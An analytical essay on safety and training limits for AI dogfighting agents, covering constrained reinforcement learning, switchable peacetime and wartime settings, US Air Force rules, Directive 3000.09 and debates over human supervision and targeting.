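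Imperfect methods of enforcing limits can greatly reduce performance. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports simulated flights of a fixed-wing drone in which an unrestricted learner earned the most reward but broke the limits most often. Two standard constrained methods never learned the task, and another behaved more safely but earned much less reward.

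The design of a filter can matter more than its strictness. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared safety filters over 1,000 simulated races each between small model cars. A filter that only avoided danger kept the car safe in 98.2 percent of races but allowed an average of one overtake per race. Another, designed to get ahead safely and stay there, kept the car safe in 98.0 percent of races and averaged 9.6 overtakes. This suggests that a filter for dogfighting should be designed to help the agent reach a firing position within the limits, not only to avoid danger.

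An agent can fly safely and still win. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent raced real drones against a human champion. Its time-trial time was 16.1 seconds, compared with the human's 17.1. In one-on-one races, it finished every time, while the human completed an average of 53 percent of the course. But a crash usually ends a drone's race, so the racing agent had a reason to avoid collisions, which the AlphaDogfight agents did not.

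### EpiSci's restrained opponent

EpiSci, one of the companies in the AlphaDogfight Trials, restrained an agent in a live trial for a different purpose. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes how Dan Robinson, chief executive of Red Six and a former member of the Royal Air Force, flew a real aircraft over southern California against a virtual Chinese J-20 fighter, which an augmented-reality visor displayed in the sky ahead of him. EpiSci's software flew the J-20 using both learned behaviour and written rules, with data from the real aircraft's GPS and motion sensors.

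The company limited the agent to behaviour that would be useful for training beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," said Chris Gentile, an EpiSci vice president. He said the agent could still react to Robinson's tactics and mistakes, which is encouraging because the limits could easily have made it passive. But the report of the trial gives no win rates and no comparison with an unrestricted version, so the evidence is one company's description of its own product. The J-20 also could not collide with anything, so the trial did not test limits meant to keep aircraft apart.

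### The case for lifting limits

Training rules exist to keep both pilots safe during practice, and an enemy has no reason to follow them. As noted earlier, the 500-foot rule can even help an enemy to shoot. According to the U.S. Navy manual, entering a cloud ends a training fight, but in combat the weather "may become your best ally". An agent that kept every training rule would give up options that its opponent still had.

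An air force may also accept losing an uncrewed aircraft. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, told the Center for Public Integrity that such aircraft could be sacrificed to draw enemy fire away from human pilots. Under the threshold formula given earlier, an uncrewed aircraft worth a tenth as much as the fighter it attacks should attack whenever its chance of success exceeds about 9 percent, compared with 50 percent for an aircraft of equal value. The argument does not apply to the converted F-16s, which have pilots aboard.

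Ben Bell, a senior machine learning engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still be effective, and that trust comes from carrying out a mission "with a high degree of success". Pilots' discomfort is poor evidence that a tactic fails, but Heron's success came in a simulator that did not count collisions, and collisions were what alarmed the pilots. Bell also expected some compromise between engineers and pilots.

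### What close attacks risk in a real fight

A collision destroys both aircraft in war as well as in practice. The Center for Public Integrity also gives a combat reason for the 500-foot rule: a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may suck metal debris into the engine. A wartime agent would still need some clearance from its target, though it might accept less than 500 feet.

The AlphaDogfight damage formula gives a rough estimate of what an agent would gain from a smaller clearance. The figures below assume that two aircraft meet head-on at 500 miles an hour each, that aim is perfect, and that the opponent holds its course while the agent breaks off with an immediate 9 g turn.

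| Clearance from the opponent | Range at which the turn begins | Share of a kill achieved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 2,750 ft | 1% |
| 200 ft | 1,730 ft | 22% |
| 100 ft | 1,220 ft | 43% |
| 17 ft | 500 ft | 85% |

Reducing the safety bubble around each aircraft to 200 feet would make head-on attacks somewhat useful, but most of the benefit comes from passes that leave almost no margin for error.

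How much the attacker's survival matters depends on how many aircraft the air force has. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds and c the chance that a successful attack also destroys the attacker. If every other attack ends with the attacker's loss, the number of kills per aircraft lost is

p / (1 − p + pc)

An agent that accepts fights it has a 51 percent chance of winning gets about 1.04 kills per loss if debris from its kills never destroys its own aircraft, and 0.94 if that happens after 10 percent of kills. For an agent that waits for a 90 percent chance, the same debris risk cuts the ratio from 9 to 4.7. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions American plans for more than 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. At one kill per loss, a fleet of that size would be gone after about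 1,000 kills. An aircraft that is routinely lost along with its target does the job of a missile, which is usually cheaper.

Those jets will fly in the same airspace as friendly pilots. Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of them, the YFQ-42A, writes that an autonomous wingman might save a pilot by distracting an opponent, but might also cause a mid-air collision between friendly aircraft. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had only to hold its height and speed inside a marked area. The agent made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. If an agent can make this mistake on such a simple task, an air force should be slow to remove its separation limit around friendly aircraft.

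Simulation may also teach an agent to overestimate its chance of success. Head-on gunnery in the trials depended on exact position data and a gun that didn't require aiming ahead of the target. If poor data cut the chance of winning from 51 percent to 41 percent, an agent trained to accept the original odds would lose more fights than it won. *Search* advises operators to judge how closely live combat matches the training conditions, including the quality of sensor data. Agents on the X-62A have since used a real infrared sensor, but no public test has tried their head-on gunnery against an enemy that jams or deceives the sensor.

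Much of the case for relaxing the limits still holds despite these replies. A rule that protects only a practice partner has no purpose against an enemy. The replies apply to limits that also protect the attacker, its wingmen or the size of the fleet.

### One agent with two settings

A sensible compromise is to give the agent separate limits for peacetime and wartime. Gorton and colleagues support a similar adjustment for training, where instructors could choose how aggressive a simulated opponent is. Engineers could store two policies, or train one policy that takes the current limit as an input.

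Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for the single policy. An ordinary policy chooses an action a from the current situation s. Theirs also receives a threshold ε, the total cost it may incur, and training aims to

maximise V_r(ε) subject to V_c(ε) ≤ ε, for every ε in a chosen range

where V_r is the expected reward and V_c the expected cost. Several agents first gather experience, each under its own threshold. The program then learns to estimate future reward and cost as

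Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε)

where ψ describes the situation and action, and z describes the effect of the threshold. Splitting the estimate in this way lets the program predict results at thresholds that no agent has tried, and it trains the final policy on those predictions.

In a dogfight, engineers would probably want to change the separation distance as well as the budget for breaches. They could add the distance to the agent's observations and calculate penalties from it. Yao and colleagues proved their error bound only for thresholds within the trained range. By the same logic, an agent trained with separation distances between 500 and 1,000 feet would be extrapolating if someone set the distance to 100 feet in wartime.

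An agent may also ignore its setting or respond in the opposite direction. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play three video games with adjustable weights on different goals. They measured whether raising a weight produced more of that goal, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (perfect agreement) to −1 (complete reversal). In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In another game, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.06. In Snake, one weight had a correlation of −0.66, so raising it tended to produce less of the intended behavior. Standard performance measures did not reliably reveal these failures.

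To test a minimum-separation setting, engineers could fly thousands of simulated fights at each of several distances and check that the closest passes get wider as the setting increases. They would also have to count breaches at every distance. Suppose settings of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 feet produced typical closest passes of 260, 450, 640, 610 and 1,050 feet. The rank correlation between setting and closest pass would be high, at 0.9, but the agent would break the 800-foot limit in most fights.

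Each setting needs its own evidence, because safe flights in one are weak evidence that the other is safe. Letting each limit be switched independently would require more testing. Five limits with two positions each give 32 combinations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a combination causes a breach on fewer than 5 percent of flights would take 59 flights without a breach. Testing all 32 combinations would therefore take 1,888 flights, compared with 118 for two fixed settings.

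### Switching at the wrong time

Changing the rules without retraining the agent is risky. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested two methods of training controllers for simulated robots. When robots could recover from collisions, the first method's robots explored an average of 20.4 sectors and the second's 19.4. When a collision stopped a robot permanently, and nobody retrained the controllers, the averages fell to 11.5 and 13.6, reversing the ranking. An air force that chose its agent by wartime performance could likewise end up with the more dangerous one for exercises.

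Engineers also need to test what happens at the moment the settings change. In one Tetris game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through, and the agent adapted after a short delay caused by the memory in its network. In a head-on pass at 500 miles an hour each, two aircraft close more than 700 feet during a half-second delay. Engineers should therefore let the settings change only when the aircraft are far apart, or have the monitor enforce the stricter limit until the agent has adjusted.

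The wrong setting is dangerous in both training and combat. An agent left in its wartime setting might pass 100 feet from a practice opponent's nose, while one left in its peacetime setting might turn away from an enemy and expose its tail. If crews chose the wrong setting once in 10,000 fights and an air force flew 50,000 mock fights a year, about five of those fights would begin with the wrong limits. A sensible design would start every flight in the peacetime setting, require a deliberate action to leave it, and show the current setting to every friendly aircraft before a fight.

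An untested wartime setting would be hard to trust, but testing it against a crewed aircraft would create the danger the limits are meant to prevent. Virtual opponents partly solve this problem. In the EpiSci trial and the first X-62A flights, real aircraft manoeuvred against opponents they could not collide with. Engineers could test close passes the same way, then repeat some of them between uncrewed aircraft over an empty range. The virtual fights would show whether the aircraft can fly the manoeuvres, but only fights between real aircraft would show whether its sensors can track an oncoming opponent well enough.

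An aircraft can already switch AI agents in flight while keeping the same safety software. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A ran a set of tests under Shield AI's software, then repeated them under Anduril's own before landing. Each program handled the mission, while separate flight software handled basic operation and safety. Engineers could keep permanent limits in the flight software and put switchable ones in the mission software, so that a wrong setting could not turn off the protection against hitting the ground.

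### Which limits lapse, change or remain

The purpose of each limit is the best guide to whether it should survive the change from practice to war.

| Limit | Against an enemy in war | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No gun attacks from the front | Lapses as a blanket ban | Collision and debris limits can cover the remaining danger |
| No flying into cloud during a fight | Lapses for suitably equipped aircraft | Cloud can hide the aircraft |
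| No driving an opponent through the hard deck | Lapses | It protects a practice partner |
| 500-foot or 1,000-foot bubble | Changes to a smaller distance | Debris and collisions still destroy the attacker |
| Hard deck | Changes to a height set by terrain and recovery | An enemy can exploit a high artificial floor |
| Test limits on load | Change to the aircraft's real limits | An enemy may turn harder |
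| Separation from friendly aircraft | Remains | A collision kills friends in war too |
| Protection from the ground and loss of control | Remains | Breaching it usually loses the aircraft |
| Checks on the line of fire | Remain | Friends or civilians may be behind the target |
| A person's ability to call off the agent | Remains where communications allow | The agent may have the wrong target or setting |

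The separation limit needs two values, a small one for enemies and the full distance for everyone else. The agent therefore has to tell enemies from other aircraft, and should keep the full distance from any aircraft it has not identified. The rules for passing at the merge also depend on identification, because an enemy might not give way to the right, but a wingman will expect the agent to do so.

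Some of the permanent limits should barely reduce an agent's effectiveness in combat. A monitor like the one flown by Singletary and colleagues barely alters a command until the aircraft nears a limit, so an agent could fight freely well above the ground. But an agent held to the 4 g cap from those tests would be easy to out-turn. Hard turns near the ground are the difficult case, because an enemy can escape by using the height that the agent needs for recovery.

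## Who decides which limits apply, and on what grounds?

In the United States, different officials set the rules for mock combat, approve test flights and approve autonomous weapons. The X-62A's dogfights were subject to the mock combat rules and flight-test approval, but the policy on autonomous weapons probably didn't apply to them.

### Training rules and waivers

Air Combat Command, which prepares the U.S. Air Force's fighter units for war, writes the training rules in Air Force Manual 11-214. Many requirements carry a tier from T-0 to T-3, and those with lower numbers generally need a more senior official to waive them. If a requirement has no tier, the unit sends its waiver request up the chain of command to Air Combat Command's director of operations. The U.S. Air Force requires every waiver to have an expiry date, and exercise directors must brief participants on the waiver before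 they fly. The office that maintains the manual prefers proposals to change a rule over requests to waive it.

Engineers who wanted to fly an agent 300 feet from a crewed F-16, perhaps to test a wartime setting, would therefore need permission from outside their team. Making a rule stricter is easier. When a unit trains against contractors' aircraft, for example, its operations group commander can impose stricter rules as local guidance. Shield AI does not say who chose the X-62A's 1,000-foot bubble.

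The manual governs people, including aircrew and the controllers who direct them, and does not mention learned policies. The pilots aboard the X-62A were presumably responsible for keeping the agent within the rules. If an aircraft had nobody aboard, a supervisor on the ground would have to take over that duty.

Air Combat Command's operations directorate writes the rules, grants many of the waivers and decides whether training data may go to agencies outside the Defense Department. Outsiders therefore have few ways to check how often it makes exceptions.

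The United Kingdom gives more of this authority to individual flying organisations. Its Military Aviation Authority expects the people responsible for each organisation to set its distances and heights. A British test unit could adapt these limits to an unusual aircraft without asking another command for a waiver, but its limits might differ from those of the squadron it flew against.

### Approving a test flight

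In military test organisations, a safety panel generally rates the risk of a planned test, and riskier tests need approval from a more senior officer. Public accounts of ACE do not name the officer who approved its flights, but the flights were rated low-risk, which suggests that approval did not have to come from one of the most senior officers. Because that rating was based on the safeguards around the agent, the approving officer did not have to decide whether the agent itself was trustworthy.

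### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

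Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under a recent law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

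A dogfighting agent might not need this review even if it carried a live gun. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, and lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritise selected targets and decide when to fire. If a pilot assigned an agent to two approaching fighters, the agent could do all the manoeuvring and shooting and still count as semi-autonomous. But if the pilot told it to attack any fighter of a certain type, the agent would count as autonomous, because a type of aircraft is not a specific group.

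The classification therefore depends on how people intend to use the software, not only on what it can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are capable of full autonomy, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a separate weapon system. That approach would suit agents that can move from one aircraft to another.

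The directive also exempts some supervised weapons that defend an aircraft against sudden attack, provided they target equipment. An agent that shot down incoming missiles could qualify, but one that attacked a crewed fighter might not.

Mock dogfights with simulated weapons appear to fall outside the directive, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Its definition of fielding also leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. This is an inference, since the directive does not name the X-62A. The converted F-16s are harder to classify, because they belong to an armed type even when they carry no ammunition, and the directive does not define "unarmed".

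| Requirement | Mock fight without live weapons | Live weapon on a test range | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force training rules | Apply | Apply, with extra live-fire procedures | Rules of engagement replace them |
| Flight-test approval | Applies to test flights | Applies | Does not apply |
| The directive's testing standards | Probably do not apply | Apply | Apply, including after software changes |
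| Legal review of the weapon | Probably does not apply | Applies if the department plans to acquire it | Must be complete |
| Senior approval | Not needed | Needed before formal development of most autonomous weapons | Needed again before fielding |

For weapons that it does cover, the directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Under its definition, minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so an agent that complied with its limits by running away would not meet that standard.

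Under the directive, software changes made after the main operational tests need further testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new senior review. ACE's engineers revised their agents between flights and switched versions in the air. Engineers could not change a fielded agent so freely, although the directive also requires that they be able to correct unintended behaviour quickly.

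### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The revision was still pending when Tan wrote in late July. No new version appears to have been public by December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

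Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

Congress may put some of the requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would write the existing review process into statute, require ways for operators to supervise and stop these systems, and create a record of failures and near misses. A head-on pass at 50 feet without a collision, which did not count as an incident in the AlphaDogfight Trials, could then count as one. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Congress had not settled the question by 22 October,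 when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged it to include such protections in the final bill.

### Safety: who accepted the risk?

The simplest reason for limits is that the people in and around a test did not agree to the risks of combat. If an unrestricted agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision in each fight, the chance of at least one collision over 200 mock fights would be 18 percent. A collision would endanger two people in the X-62A and at least one in the F-16. In war, a commander can weigh that danger against the harm an enemy aircraft might do. A test offers no comparable benefit, because the team can learn much of what it needs at a greater distance or against a virtual opponent.

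Test pilots volunteer for dangerous work, and Colonel Valpiani called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" even between humans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But volunteers accept only the risks they know about, and ACE's pilots agreed to flights rated low risk. The people under the flight path had not agreed to any risk.

This is the strongest of the three arguments for limits on test flights, and it also shows where the limits could be looser. If two uncrewed aircraft fought over an empty range, a close pass would endanger only the aircraft. A separation bubble around a virtual opponent protects nobody, although it may still help train an agent that will later fly against people.

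### Trust: would pilots fly with it?

General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, argued that fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were fully satisfied that the aircraft were trustworthy and safe to fly with. His prediction rests on experience rather than measurement, but it is plausible because an aircraft that pilots refuse to fly beside has little value, however well it fights.

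ACE's managers planned to earn that trust gradually. Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, proposed "increasingly realistic experimentation", from simulation through small drones to full-sized jets, along with methods designed for human pilots. The programme later skipped the scaled-down aircraft and went straight to the X-62A.

The programme also tried to measure trust directly. DARPA announced in 2021 that pilots had flown in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's control inputs, so it appeared to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying. Researchers looked for signs of whether that pilot trusted the AI, but the announcement gave no results.

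Such readings are hard to interpret because a faster heartbeat could come from distrust, hard turns or the pilot's other work. Even a perfect measure of trust would show only how the pilot felt, and a pilot can feel comfortable with an unreliable agent. A safety pilot who trusts the agent too little takes over unnecessarily, but too much trust could delay a necessary takeover.

Pilots' unease can still be useful evidence. On the X-62A, it exposed the excessive closure rate that Shield AI then corrected. But trust alone is a weak reason for choosing a particular numerical limit. Pilots' approval would not make an agent safe if it sometimes came within 100 feet. And if pilots disliked passes at 800 feet that were demonstrably safe, the air force could widen the bubble or help them get used to the agent.

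### Ethics: judgement or compliance?

In a 2024 statement on ACE, reported by DefenseScoop, the Defense Department divided the limits into "safety requirements" (flight envelope protection and collision avoidance) and "ethical requirements" (training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire).

The division is a little odd, because the Air Force itself defines training rules as rules that protect flight safety. The ethical label fits avenues of fire better, since they concern people who might be shot. Perhaps the department meant that an agent should follow rules that people have agreed to, even when breaking them would help it win.

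Obeying those rules does not show ethical judgement, because an agent penalised for entering a 500-foot bubble learns to stay out of it whether the bubble surrounds a person or an empty drone. The difference between obedience and judgement would appear when a rule conflicts with its purpose. If a third aircraft strayed into the fight, a pilot might avoid hitting it by passing 400 feet from the opponent. The Air Force's manual allows for "sound aircrew judgement" in situations it does not clearly define. An agent would make that choice reliably only if its training or its monitor had ranked the two dangers correctly beforehand.

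Compliance still has ethical value. A human pilot with excellent judgement can be tired, frightened or keen to win, and even Banger routinely broke the separation rule in simulation. An agent that reliably kept its distance might protect people better. But the ethical judgement belongs to the people who chose the limits and decided which should take priority. Under the directive's AI principles, personnel likewise remain responsible for how they develop and use these systems.

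### Human judgement at machine speed

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said of future combat, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He accepted that people could supervise an AI, but thought that trying to intervene would lose the fight. He said the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI needs a microsecond.

If Kendall's microsecond refers to flying, it is an exaggeration, because the AlphaDogfight agents changed their commands only ten to fifty times a second. But his main point holds for approving individual shots. Under the trials' damage formula, two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 500 miles an hour, cross the gun's range in 1.7 seconds. If the agent had to wait one second for permission after its target came into range, a perfectly aimed pass would do 56 percent of the damage needed for a kill instead of 85 percent.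 With a two-second wait, the target would be out of range before the agent could fire.

The ability to call off an attack is different because it doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage until someone uses it. A commander who discovers that the target is friendly should stop the agent, even if that means losing the fight.

The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Kendall's claim is therefore compatible with the directive.

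Limits set in advance are supposed to connect the human decision to what the agent does later. A commander might assign an agent to two identified enemy fighters, confine it to a block of airspace for ten minutes and forbid it to fire when an unidentified aircraft is near the line of fire. The agent would then fight at its own speed. If it could not finish within those limits, it would have to break off or ask an operator for instructions.

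This arrangement is sensible, but the commander's decision can become outdated. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers about 83 miles in ten minutes, so it could enter airspace that was empty when the commander approved the attack. The agent would have to detect the airliner, and jamming could prevent an operator from helping. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but gives the agent less time to win the fight.

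Critics also doubt that supervision means much at these speeds. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that concern from a Washington hearing on AI targeting. It applies strongly to a two-second gun attack, which could be over before a supervisor recognised a mistake. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies between weapons and situations, so the word doesn't settle how much supervision is enough. That flexibility lets one policy cover many kinds of weapon, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

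In his 2021 slides, Javorsek listed the human's place "on the loop" as debatable but treated it as certain that pilots without AI assistance would lose to opponents who had it. Even if he is right, that is a reason to use agents, and it does not determine which decisions people should hand over to them.

### Who may be attacked

The strongest objection from critics of autonomous weapons is that limits on how an agent flies do not determine whom it may attack. An agent could keep 500 feet from every aircraft, stay above the hard deck and fire only along a clear line, and still shoot down an airliner. It could also fire on a crew parachuting from a crippled aircraft, which the law of war forbids. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their concerns include accountability, proportionality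 and whether such weapons can distinguish lawful targets from civilians. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

Defenders can reply that other rules cover targeting. The directive requires a legal review, and before approving an autonomous weapon's development, senior officials must check that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification could make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Human control does not rule out terrible mistakes, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misidentified an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing 290 people.

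The reply describes the policy reasonably, but outsiders cannot tell how well the policy works. A 2019 congressional report quoted by Human Rights Watch found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department must now report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the law does not require it to give the public the same information.

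The objection is therefore correct about what flight-safety limits can justify. A record of safe mock dogfights could support letting an agent fly near people, but not letting it choose whom to shoot, because the test team has already chosen the opponent in a mock dogfight.
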